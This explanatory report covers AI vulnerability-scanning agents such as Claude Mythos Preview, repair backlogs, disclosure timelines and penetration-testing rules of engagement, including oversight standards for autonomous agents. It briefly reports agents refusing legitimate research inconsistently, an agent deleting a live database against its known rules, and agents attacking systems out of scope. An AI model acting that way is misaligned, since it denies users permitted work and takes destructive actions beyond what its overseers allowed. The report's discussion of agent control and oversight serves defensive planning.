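Project Glasswing has produced by far the largest counts. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of those serious ones and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real. They confirmed 1,094 (62.4% of those examined) as high or critical, and found the other 493 real ones less serious than the model had rated them.

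A confirmation rate of 90.6% is good at this scale, but it applies only to flaws that the model had rated as serious. According to Anthropic (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidates by 2 November, and reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. The newer rate covers all severities and several Claude models, so the rise from 90.6% doesn't show that the findings became more accurate. In both counts, reviewers had not yet checked most of the candidates.

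The 94.2% true-positive rate is evidence that the model seldom invents flaws, but it is little guide to how many of the flaws were new. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix, so a finding can count as a true positive when someone else has already reported it. In November, Anthropic also lowered three of its totals after finding that many of its reports duplicated others of its own.

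Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings in Anthropic's public record about five months into the project. Among findings that both Claude and a program's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the outside firms' checks in May found a gap in the same direction. The hospital should expect that many of the flaws the agent rates urgent can wait.

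Garrity also doubts the high rate of valid findings, because Anthropic had withdrawn more entries (245) than maintainers had fixed (202). This objection is weaker. Anthropic withdraws an entry when a finding proves mistaken or already known, but also when someone edits its details and it gets a new entry, so the number of withdrawals doesn't show how many findings were wrong. The number of fixes mostly depends on how much time maintainers have.

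Companies that scanned their own code report broadly similar accuracy. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for millions of websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considers the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) says that the company ran the Mythos model on more than fifty of its own code repositories and set its system to report too much rather than too little. A second agent then tried to disprove each finding, and another checked whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside, which Cloudflare considers the most important step.

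Cloudflare estimates that one agent session usefully covers perhaps a tenth of one per cent of a 100,000-line program, so it typically ran about fifty agents at once, each on a narrow question. The model also sometimes refused legitimate research, and did so inconsistently. If the hospital asked one agent to check the booking website's code and it reported nothing, the code might be sound, or the agent might have read very little of it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) likewise describes early users whose results depended on how well people directed the models and checked the models' work.

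### Following one flaw to the next

In 2025, agents were weakest at following up on the flaws they found. In Lin and colleagues' trial, the best professionals tended to build on a flaw, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. This ability seems to have changed more than any other since. Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same system as Mythos Preview, and they found a fair number of the same bugs. But they tended to stop after describing a bug, whereas Mythos Preview could combine several minor ones into a working attack.

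Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached the same conclusion in a different way. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI also cites the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose cyber ranges take a long chain of steps to complete. Mythos Preview completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done even once. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

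The most dramatic claim about depth comes from a test on classified US government systems. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. An unnamed US official later told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*).

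The two accounts differ on whether the model exploited the flaws it found, which is what separates a penetration test from a scan. Neither the National Security Agency nor Anthropic would comment. The Next Web (2026) adds that the test was not an intrusion from outside and that the Associated Press relied on that one official. It seems safest to treat the episode only as evidence that the model quickly finds flaws in closely guarded systems. Neither Warner nor the official said how many flaws it found or how many of them earlier tests had missed, so we can't tell from the episode how much the agent added.

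### Would anyone else have found them?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the best evidence on whether agents find flaws that other tests miss. Firefox is a hard target because Mozilla and outside researchers have tested it intensively for many years. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 security flaws in one release. Mythos Preview, a newer model, then led to fixes for 271 in a later release.

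*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The sample Mozilla published includes one flaw that had been in the browser for 15 years and another that had been there for 20. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423, and Mozilla's own staff found another 111 besides the 271. About a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models and a third from older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 310 of the 423, or nearly three quarters.

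The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla had seen none among these flaws that an elite human researcher could not have found. But no researcher had found and reported the 15-year-old flaw. For an owner, the useful comparison is with what other tests found in the time they had, not with what an expert could have found given unlimited time. On Firefox, the agents found far more than the other tests.

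Most of these flaws would not let an attacker take over the browser by themselves, because an attacker generally needs several flaws to get through its layers of defence. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity if it causes a dangerous kind of failure, and usually doesn't build an exploit before doing so. The agents' logs also contained many attempts to use a route that researchers had exploited in earlier years, but a change that Mozilla had made to the browser's design stopped them. A hospital could use its own agent's logs to learn which of its protections were working.

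Epoch AI's June review is the main reason not to credit all of this to the new model. Across 21 notable organisations, published high and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Partners received Mythos Preview in April, which could explain the rise, but they also began to search much harder, using free credits from Anthropic. An older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI therefore judged that the new model was clearly better at building exploits, but that its only clear gains in finding flaws were fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter. It also cautions that the partners were not neutral sources.

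The same objection applies to Firefox. Between finding the 22 flaws and the 271, Mozilla also built a much better system for running the models, which it gives as one of the two main reasons for its progress. Cloudflare's experience with other models points the same way.

A search of the file-transfer tool curl came closer to a controlled comparison. Curl is among the most heavily examined programs in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then searched the code and reported five findings, one of which was a real vulnerability of low severity. According to Garrity's breakdown, three of the others were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than the earlier tools had.

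The curl result covers only one program, and later work suggests that heavily examined code is not always so clean. OpenAI's November run found hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel, which is also among the most examined programs anywhere. But OpenAI did not report what an older model would have found for the same money, so the run doesn't settle Epoch AI's question either.

The answer affects what the hospital should buy. If money and a good scaffold explain most of the gain, a generally available model would find most of the flaws, and the hospital has no need to apply for a restricted one. If the model explains most of the gain, access to a restricted one is worth some effort. The hospital could find out by repeating what happened to curl. It could have a generally available model read the booking website's code until further runs find nothing new, then pay for one scan with a stronger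 model. The number of real flaws the second scan adds would measure the stronger model's benefit on that code.

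## What happens to the findings before the flaws are repaired?

An agent could read the code of the hospital's booking website overnight, but perhaps only one developer at the firm that wrote the site knows it well, and that developer has other customers. Until the developer repairs a flaw, the hospital has both the flaw and a new written account of it. How much a self-test helps therefore depends on how long the flaws go unrepaired and who can read the findings in the meantime.

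### The repair queue

The most detailed public figures on the wait for repairs come from Project Glasswing, where Anthropic keeps a running count of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws but not yet reported them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself and probably misses some. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down so they had time to design patches.

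Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average probably underestimates how long repairs will take, because it leaves out the 455 flaws still waiting for a patch, which include the slowest to repair.

In May, Anthropic also gave totals for flaws of every severity, and in November Anthropic updated them.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
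| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 23 weeks, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Reports grew by about 150 a week, while maintainers patched about 23 a week. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. They probably have less to fix than the backlog suggests. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some of those won't be real flaws, and maintainers will choose not to fix others.

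Maintainers have released patches for 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them. That rate is low, but it is a fairer measure than the one critics have used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) sets 217 fixes against 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. Most of those 37,966 findings have never been reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German site about AI, explains that the 217 covers only entries that Anthropic's public record marks as fixed, while the 629 covers every patch maintainers have released.

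Maintainers are one bottleneck, and review at Anthropic is another. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in October most of the candidate flaws were still waiting for a person to check them because the company did not have enough reviewers. The new service sends unreviewed reports straight to projects that ask for them, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it for projects that can already keep up with verified serious reports. This shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to maintainers, who are also short of time.

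According to KIberblick, the maintainers of curl have since 26 October accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public entries in the project's issue list, because so many reports were arriving. They decided that these flaws don't justify the extra work of handling reports in private. Attackers can therefore read about these flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

KIberblick also runs a small AI search for flaws in open-source software. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have repaired 80% of them. Its average of eight findings per project is close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the average number of findings doesn't explain the difference. KIberblick credits its practice of checking every finding and attaching a reproducible proof before a maintainer sees it. The projects may have had simpler flaws or more time, and KIberblick has an interest in praising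 its own method. Still, the result fits what maintainers say they need, and the hospital could ask any agent for the same checks and proofs before the developer gets a list.

### Owners repair their own code faster

Companies that scan their own code seem to repair flaws much faster. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Claude Security's release. That is about 700 a week, 30 times the rate at which open-source maintainers patched Glasswing's findings. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership. A company can change its own code as soon as it chooses, whereas an outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source program has to report it privately and wait for a volunteer to fix it.

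The two rates are not strictly comparable because Anthropic didn't give the number of companies or the severity of the flaws. The total could come from about a thousand companies fixing two trivial flaws each. Some of the patches may also be wrong. If they were wrong as often as the AI-written patches in the check that Diecks described, 420 to 840 of the 2,100 would need redoing, though the person who approves each patch should catch some of the bad ones.

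The hospital falls between these cases. It owns the website's code and can order a repair, but it depends on an outside firm to write one. Before running an agent, it could settle in the contract how many repairs the firm will make each week and at what price.

Money and staff have begun to move towards repair. Anthropic wrote in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, and that many Glasswing partners already used the model to write patches. In August, it set aside $35 million in usage credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reports on a similar effort at Red Hat, a software company that IBM owns. Those 400 repairs are useful, but they amount to less than a tenth of Anthropic's backlog alone.

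### Four hundred flaws at twenty a week

Suppose a large organisation runs one scan, finds 400 serious flaws, as many as Cloudflare did, and repairs 20 a week. The repairs take 20 weeks, and the average flaw waits ten weeks, or 70 days. If a *flaw-day* is one day on which one flaw is written up but unrepaired, the scan creates 400 × 70 = 28,000 flaw-days.

Doubling the repair rate would halve that figure. Scanning in stages would cut it by more, without extra staff. If the organisation scans a quarter of its code at a time and repairs every flaw it finds before scanning the next quarter, each batch of 100 flaws takes five weeks to repair and the average flaw waits two and a half. The total falls to 7,000 flaw-days, and the last repair still happens in week 20.

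But scanning in stages can delay the most important repairs, because the organisation can't repair flaws it hasn't found. Suppose criminals would use only 20 of the 400 flaws. If the organisation scans everything at once and sorts the list correctly, it can repair all 20 in the first week, for a total of about 70 flaw-days from the start. With four stages and five of the dangerous flaws in each, the total is more than 1,000, because the last five aren't found until week 15. Scanning in stages protects better against theft of the list, but it gives outsiders more time to find the flaws independently. An organisation that trusts its storage should therefore do the whole scan at once, while one that doesn't should start with the systems that outsiders can reach.

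Flaws that nobody else knows about are harder to rank. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises defenders to start with everything in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, then to use a public scoring system that estimates each day how likely a published flaw is to be exploited within 30 days. Both work well for other people's software, but neither includes the booking website's flaws, since the hospital has the only copy of the site. Someone has to judge whether an outsider can reach each flaw and what it would expose, because the model's own severity ratings tend to be too high.

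### Who can read the list

A scanner's report lists possible weaknesses, but an agent that has confirmed its findings on a replica can leave behind a working exploit for each flaw and an account of how two small flaws combine. At least five groups may hold a copy of these findings.

The hospital's own security staff and the firm that runs the test both have the list of flaws, and the developer who makes the repairs needs at least part of it. The findings also go into the *ticket system*, the software in which staff assign and track jobs. Because this system is meant to show people what work is outstanding, a large IT department and several contractors may be able to search it. A team that encrypts the report can still expose the findings by copying them into tickets.

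The model's developer may be the fifth holder of the findings. If the model runs on the developer's computers, everything the agent reads and writes passes through them. Developers commonly keep such text for some weeks to look for abuse. They may keep text flagged by their filters for longer, which could include much of a self-test because it looks like hacking. The hospital should ask how long the developer keeps the agent's sessions, which employees can read them and whether a contract can shorten the period. It could also run a model on its own computers so that the developer never receives the findings.

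The agent's session logs need as much protection as the report, because they record every command and every reply. They may include passwords that the agent found, or a patient's record that briefly appeared on a screen. Deleting the report does not remove this data from the logs.

Denying customers direct access to the model, as Anthropic does in Claude Security, makes it harder for a malicious customer to misuse it. This doesn't protect a customer whose findings are stolen, because the thief no longer needs the model to find the flaws.

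Glasswing partners were at first bound by confidentiality agreements they had requested. Anthropic later relaxed the agreements so that partners could share findings and good practice with other companies' security teams and the public, according to Tech Brew's *the mythos black box opens*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds that regulators had privately pressed for this. Sharing makes sense for flaws in software that many organisations use, since a bank that knows about one can protect itself, but the hospital has no such reason to share findings about a website that only it uses.

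Anthropic keeps a public record that can prove a finding exists without revealing it. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a short string that a program computes from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the string, and changing a single letter of the document would produce a different string. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainer, the record shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after the report, and the project's name only when the time allowed for repair has ended. Anyone can then check that the published details match the hash from months earlier. A hospital could likewise give its auditor hashes to show what it knew and when, without revealing the flaws.

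### Leaks so far

There is no well-documented case of criminals stealing the results of an organisation's AI self-test and using them. The nearest precedents involve hacking tools, reports from human researchers and access to a model.

The worst leak began in 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started to publish hacking tools that most experts attribute to the US National Security Agency. In May 2017 attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. Its victims included English hospitals that had no connection to the tools or the agency. The UK's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, and the health service estimated that it led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

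A theft from the security company FireEye did much less damage. In December 2020 the company announced that attackers, probably working for a government, had stolen the tools it used to test customers' defences. FireEye said that none of the tools relied on flaws unknown to the software's makers, and it published hundreds of ways to detect them at the same time, so defenders could protect themselves straight away. A list of unpatched flaws from a self-test would be far more useful to a thief, and the owner could not publish a warning without telling everyone else about the flaws.

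HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, disclosed in July 2022 that an employee had read researchers' reports and submitted some of the same flaws to customers separately to collect the payments. Encryption does little to stop someone whose job includes reading the reports. After a customer complained, HackerOne traced the employee through its records of who had opened which report. A hospital should therefore be able to see who has opened each finding, and should check that its testing firm can too.

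The fourth case is the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reports that members of a private online group had reached the model through a contractor's system and had been using it since its limited release. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the activity extended beyond the contractor's environment. The reports concern access to the model, not to any partner's findings, but the weak point was a contractor, and a self-test usually gives contractors access to the findings too.

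### Does finding a flaw without repairing it make things worse?

Some managers would rather not know about flaws they can't afford to repair. They have a point, because a test that leads to no repairs leaves every flaw in place, creates a record that somebody could steal, and exposes the organization to the legal consequences of having known. But the flaws were there before the test, and other people can look for them.

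Whether the risk of a leak outweighs the benefit of testing depends partly on how quickly the flaw is repaired. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance per year of finding and using a certain flaw without help. If the hospital finds the flaw and repairs it within ten weeks, the chance for that year falls to about 1%, so the test removes four percentage points of risk. For that flaw, the test is worthwhile if the chance that the record reaches someone who uses it within those ten weeks is below 4%. If the repair takes a year, the test removes no risk during that year, and a leak can only add to it.

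The answer depends heavily on the 5%, and the evidence on it is mixed. VulnCheck has tracked 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited, less than 0.5%. At that level, even a small chance of a leak could outweigh the benefit of repairing an average flaw quickly. But makers often patch a flaw before it becomes public, which makes it less attractive to attackers, and many of the 442 are recent. The count is also poor evidence about flaws that attackers found and nobody else noticed.

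Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports, without giving a figure, that different parties are independently finding the same flaws more often as models improve. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's own record rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, but Anthropic uses "duplicate" there for a finding that matched another of its own. VulnCheck misreads the rise as a sign that others find the flaws while reports wait. The repeats still lend weak support to that idea, since a model that keeps finding the same flaw for one user could well find it for another. If the chance of independent discovery were 20% a year, repairing a flaw in ten weeks would remove about 16 of those 20 percentage points of risk, and a self-test would be worth running even with fairly poor security around the results.

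The hospital can also act on a flaw before it has a patch. It can turn off the affected feature, allow access only from inside the building, or watch for anyone trying to use the flaw. If the manufacturer of an old infusion pump no longer issues updates, moving the pump to a separate part of the network may be the only fix. A manager who says the hospital can't afford to fix the flaws it finds may be thinking only of patches.

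Avoiding tests so as not to know about flaws offers less legal protection than it seems to. In October 2025 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million after thieves took the personal data of 6.6 million people. The regulator noted that Capita had never fixed one of the weaknesses the intruders used, though people had flagged it at least three times. That should worry anyone who commissions a test and files the report away without fixing the flaws. But the regulator also criticised Capita for testing too little, so not testing would not have protected the company either.

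An organisation that can't repair everything should be able to show that it read the findings, decided what to repair first and gave a reason for each flaw it left. It can defend a dated decision to accept a minor risk much more easily than a failure to read the report.

### How long the maker gets

This changes when the flaw is in somebody else's software. If a hospital's agent finds a flaw in a spare pump, the hospital can't repair it, and other hospitals have the same pump. The usual practice is *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the maker privately and allowing time for a repair before publishing. For years the usual period was 90 days. In November 2026, two of the most prolific finders of flaws announced within days of each other that they would shorten it. They were Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software.

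| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 90 days | 90 days |
| Next | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others |
| Does severity matter? | No | Yes |
| After a patch | No extra delay | Usually 30 days before full technical details |

According to Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*, Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for users to install patches. Attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so she treats the time between patch and exploit as roughly zero. The team also no longer has time to negotiate over each flaw, because it finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. It ignores severity because severity affects how much harm a flaw could do but not how likely attackers are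 to find it.

Project Zero asked the makers it reports to most often what would go wrong if it shortened its deadline. They worried most that an abrupt change would put unrepaired flaws in attackers' hands while makers were still improving their processes. They also warned that staff would repair flaws with the nearest deadlines before worse flaws that had none, and that makers who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. The team is therefore shortening the deadline in steps.

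The repair rates above suggest that these worries are reasonable. An organisation that repairs 20 flaws a week would fix about 257 of 400 reported flaws in 90 days. In 30 days it would fix about 86, and the other 314 would become public without a patch. To fix all 400 in 30 days, it would have to repair about 93 a week.

Several exceptions in Anthropic's rules would prevent the worst of this. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers who are making progress 14 more days if they ask, and provides for agreeing on a manageable pace before Anthropic sends one project a large number of findings. The period falls to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. For software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, Anthropic will work out a timetable with the maker, and a hospital pump would presumably qualify.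 It has also given maintainers 30 more days, starting in mid-November, to deal with serious reports already past the old deadline, after which it will publish them.

Withholding the details of a flaw may protect systems less than it used to. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week, naming the maker, the product and the deadline but giving no details of the flaw (Willis, 2025). InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If Madhavapeddy is right, even a product's name and a date may be enough for an attacker to know where to send an agent. The hospital should be similarly careful about announcing that it has just tested a particular system.

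The hospital sets its own deadline for repairing flaws in its website and has no reason to publish anything. Sensible starting deadlines would be seven days for a flaw that someone is exploiting and 30 days for other serious flaws. The hospital could then limit each scan to what the developer can repair within 30 days, which is about 20 serious findings at five repairs a week.

The 2008 guide by Scarfone and colleagues makes testers responsible for storing results safely, including encrypting them, limiting access and destroying data no longer needed. This advice still applies, and destruction matters more with an agent because it records so much. The hospital needs the exploit until someone has run it against the patched website and seen it fail. After that, it can destroy the exploit and the session logs, have the testing firm and the model's developer delete their copies, and keep a short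 record of the flaw and the dates of its discovery and repair. Before destroying anything, it should ask whether the firm that wrote the website reused the code for other customers, because their sites would still have the flaw.

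## What rules bind people who attack systems with permission?

Penetration testers and their clients have spent decades working out what a tester may do, and the hospital can adopt most of their rules. The 2008 NIST guide by Scarfone and colleagues includes a template for rules of engagement. Working testers wrote the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) for each other. The most concrete source is *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), in which the US General Services Administration (GSA) sets the terms for tests of its own systems.

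### Rules of engagement, item by item

Testers first need a list of targets. The NIST template has the owner identify the systems that testers may attack, and PTES tells testers to confirm who owns each address before testing it. Addresses change hands and people mistype them, so a tester who trusts the list without checking may break into a stranger's machine. GSA takes its list from the security plan each of its systems should already have, which avoids arguments about the boundary just before the test.

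Exclusions are systems that a tester could reach but must leave alone. GSA treats connections to other organisations as out of scope until those organisations agree to a test. Before signing, the owner must also notify its cloud provider, its internet provider and anyone who shares its platform. Otherwise, others on the platform could suffer an outage without warning, or the provider could mistake the test for a real attack and cut the owner off.

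Testing only during agreed hours protects most users from harm and lets security staff treat an attack at any other time as real. Testing copies would reduce the risk to users further, but since 2012 GSA has generally required tests of production systems so that the results reflect the risks of the system in use.

Some actions are forbidden at any hour. GSA doesn't currently authorise *denial of service* tests, which try to overwhelm a system until it stops responding. Its testers may not introduce new flaws. They also may not alter logs to hide what they did, because the owner needs reliable logs to tell what the test changed. Other rules limit how fast testers may work. *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, from the testing firm Praetorian, caps one kind of password guessing at one attempt per account per hour. Many systems lock an account after a few wrong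 guesses, so a careless tester could lock a whole hospital ward out of its computers. GSA accepts that a test may disable some accounts anyway and makes the owner responsible for resetting them promptly.

Rules on data handling keep the test itself from causing a leak. The NIST guide has storage rules, and PTES also requires testers to mask passwords in their reports and destroy the data they gathered once the client accepts the final version.

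The emergency contact takes little effort to arrange but is easy to neglect. A tester who notices that a server has stopped responding needs a named person who will answer the phone at any hour. Staff need the number too, so that if they spot an intruder they can check whether it is the tester before calling the police.

GSA's testers must stop at once if they find a reportable incident, such as signs of a real break-in, and may resume only when the system's owner and its security officers approve. Continuing would mix the testers' traces with the intruder's. The Art of Service's *PTES-PRE-2*, a summary of that part of PTES, also calls for written conditions under which testers must pause or stop to protect business operations. For the hospital, a sensible condition would be a call from a ward about slow computers.

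Testers who get into a system may leave behind new accounts, files or a way back in that a criminal could use. PTES has them remove these and restore the settings they changed, and GSA forbids them to keep access after the testing window closes. Clean-up can fail, so GSA also has the owner back up the system before the test.

### Bug bounties: rules for strangers

The owner and the researchers in a bug bounty never meet to go through these items, so the published rules have to work for strangers. CISA's 2020 directive came with a template for the reporting policy that federal agencies must publish, and the template's terms are typical of bounties too.

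Under the template, researchers may use an exploit only as far as they need to confirm that a flaw exists. They may not use it to take data, keep access or move on to other systems. This permission is much narrower than a penetration tester's, because an organization running a bounty can't supervise many strangers inside its network or tell the honest ones from the others. The ban on disrupting services also matters more in a bounty, because several researchers may be testing one server without knowing about each other.

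A researcher who comes across sensitive data must stop testing, tell the agency immediately and tell nobody else. If the hospital's booking website shows a researcher another patient's appointment, that one record is enough to prove the flaw. Opening forty more to measure the damage would add little to the report and expose those patients' data.

In return, the agency promises *safe harbour*, meaning it will treat good-faith research under the policy as authorised and won't recommend or pursue legal action. Without that promise, someone who came across a flaw might keep quiet about it. The promise comes from that agency alone, and its legal force is a separate question.

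CISA's template also asks researchers not to send large numbers of low-quality reports. When CISA wrote it, most such reports came from people running scanners.

### What happened when AI began to write the reports

In June 2025 the start-up XBOW announced that its AI penetration tester had reached the top of HackerOne's US rankings. By XBOW's own count, the agent had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Programmes had accepted 433 (41%), fixing the flaws in 130 and acknowledging another 303, mostly in programmes that pay nothing. Another 208 (20%) were duplicates, programmes or XBOW had closed 245 (23%) as informative or not applicable, and about 160 were awaiting a decision. The agent worked by itself, but XBOW's staff reviewed each finding before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

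Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of the year's security reports were AI-made junk, and that only about 5% of all reports had described a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four people half an hour to three hours each. The project was therefore spending at least 30 hours of its members' time on reports for every real flaw, and in bad cases far more.

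Curl had by then begun to ask reporters whether they had used AI, and to ban those who sent junk. At the end of January 2026, after spending about $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, it stopped paying for reports so that people would have less incentive to send junk. But in autumn 2025 Stenberg had praised a long list of problems that one researcher found with AI-assisted tools, and the list led to dozens of fixes. The difference seems to be mainly whether someone competent checked the output before sending it, which both HackerOne's policy and curl's terms push reporters to do.

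*FAST* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document that anyone may propose for discussion), would set common rules for how such reports grade severity and what they should contain. Each programme's own scope and rules would still determine what people may test. The hospital should expect AI-made reports as soon as it publishes an address for them, whether or not it runs its own agent. It could require each report to include a proof that a person has checked, as with its own agent's findings.

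### What the rules take for granted

All these rules rely on a person to apply them. Suppose a tester on the booking website follows a link to a payment page that carries the hospital's logo but runs on another company's server, which the list of targets may not mention. A sensible person would hesitate, look up who owns the server and call the contact. The rules don't tell testers to hesitate because sensible people do so without being told. Agents have attacked systems outside their scope, and an agent that takes the logo as proof of ownership could do so without meaning to break a rule.

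Fear of the consequences also restrains human testers. GSA grants permission to specific members of a test team, who sign the rules and could lose their job, their clients or their liberty if they break them. An agent has none of these to lose, so any deterrent has to work on whoever runs it. Written instructions alone are a poor substitute for a deterrent. Resilient Cyber's *AARM and the Case for Standardizing* describes an incident at PocketOS in which a coding agent deleted a live database in nine seconds, although it could list the exact safety rules it had broken.

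A tester who works mostly by hand also moves slowly enough for the owner to notice trouble and call. In the university trial, ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, so someone watching might have to follow eight lines of attack.

Under one GSA rule, owners agree not to change the system until the test ends, so that it stays the same while testers work. That is practical for a two-week test, but if an agent tests continuously, the test never ends and the rule would forbid every repair. The hospital would have to freeze the website only during each run and let the developer work between runs.

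People who rewrite the rules for agents mostly try to replace promises with technical controls. The testing firm Sprocket Security's own rules, *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents*, require a scope that software can read. Staff test the enforcement on targets known to be out of scope. Techniques that destroy data or overload a service are off by default.

### The OWASP standard

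The most detailed rewrite of these rules is OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*, known as APTS. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in web applications. Version 0.1.0 of the standard appeared in April 2026. It covers products, services and in-house agents, and sets rules for how they operate but not for how they find flaws. Its 173 requirements are grouped into eight domains and three cumulative tiers.

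| Domain | Requirements | Of which Tier 1 | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope enforcement | 26 | 9 | Which systems the agent may touch, and when |
| Safety controls | 20 | 6 | Limits on harm, emergency stop, undoing changes |
| Human oversight | 19 | 13 | Approvals, monitoring, intervention |
| Graduated autonomy | 28 | 11 | What the agent may decide at each level |
| Auditability | 20 | 7 | Logs and evidence |
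| Manipulation resistance | 23 | 13 | Attempts to trick the agent |
| Supply chain trust | 22 | 10 | The model's provider and the customer's data |
| Reporting | 15 | 3 | Accuracy and coverage of the findings |

OWASP's *APTS*, the project's own summary, describes three tiers of requirements. A platform at Tier 1 (72 requirements) stays within scope, stops immediately on command and keeps a record. Tier 2 adds 85 requirements, including records that nobody can secretly alter and findings that others can verify. Tier 3 adds 16 and is meant for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous agents. Every Tier 1 requirement is mandatory (a "must"), but 13 of the 16 that Tier 3 adds are recommendations (a "should"). The three mandatory additions are to verify that the agent is contained, to attack the barriers between customers' data, and to prove that data has been destroyed.

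The standard also has four levels of autonomy, which an unsigned critical post, *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), summarises. At L1, the agent carries out one technique when a person tells it to, then stops. At L2, it can link several steps within one phase but must ask before it moves from exploring a system to exploiting it. At L3, it can run a whole attack inside boundaries that people approved beforehand. At L4, it manages campaigns against many targets and finds new ones itself, while people review periodic summaries. The university's trial of ARTEMIS comes closest to L3, but with more supervision than L3 requires.

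These levels depend on which decisions a person keeps. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) proposed an earlier six-level scale, which mostly grades tools by how many jobs they do (planning, scanning, exploiting and repairing). A hospital would learn less from that scale, because a tool that does every job could still need a person's permission before each one.

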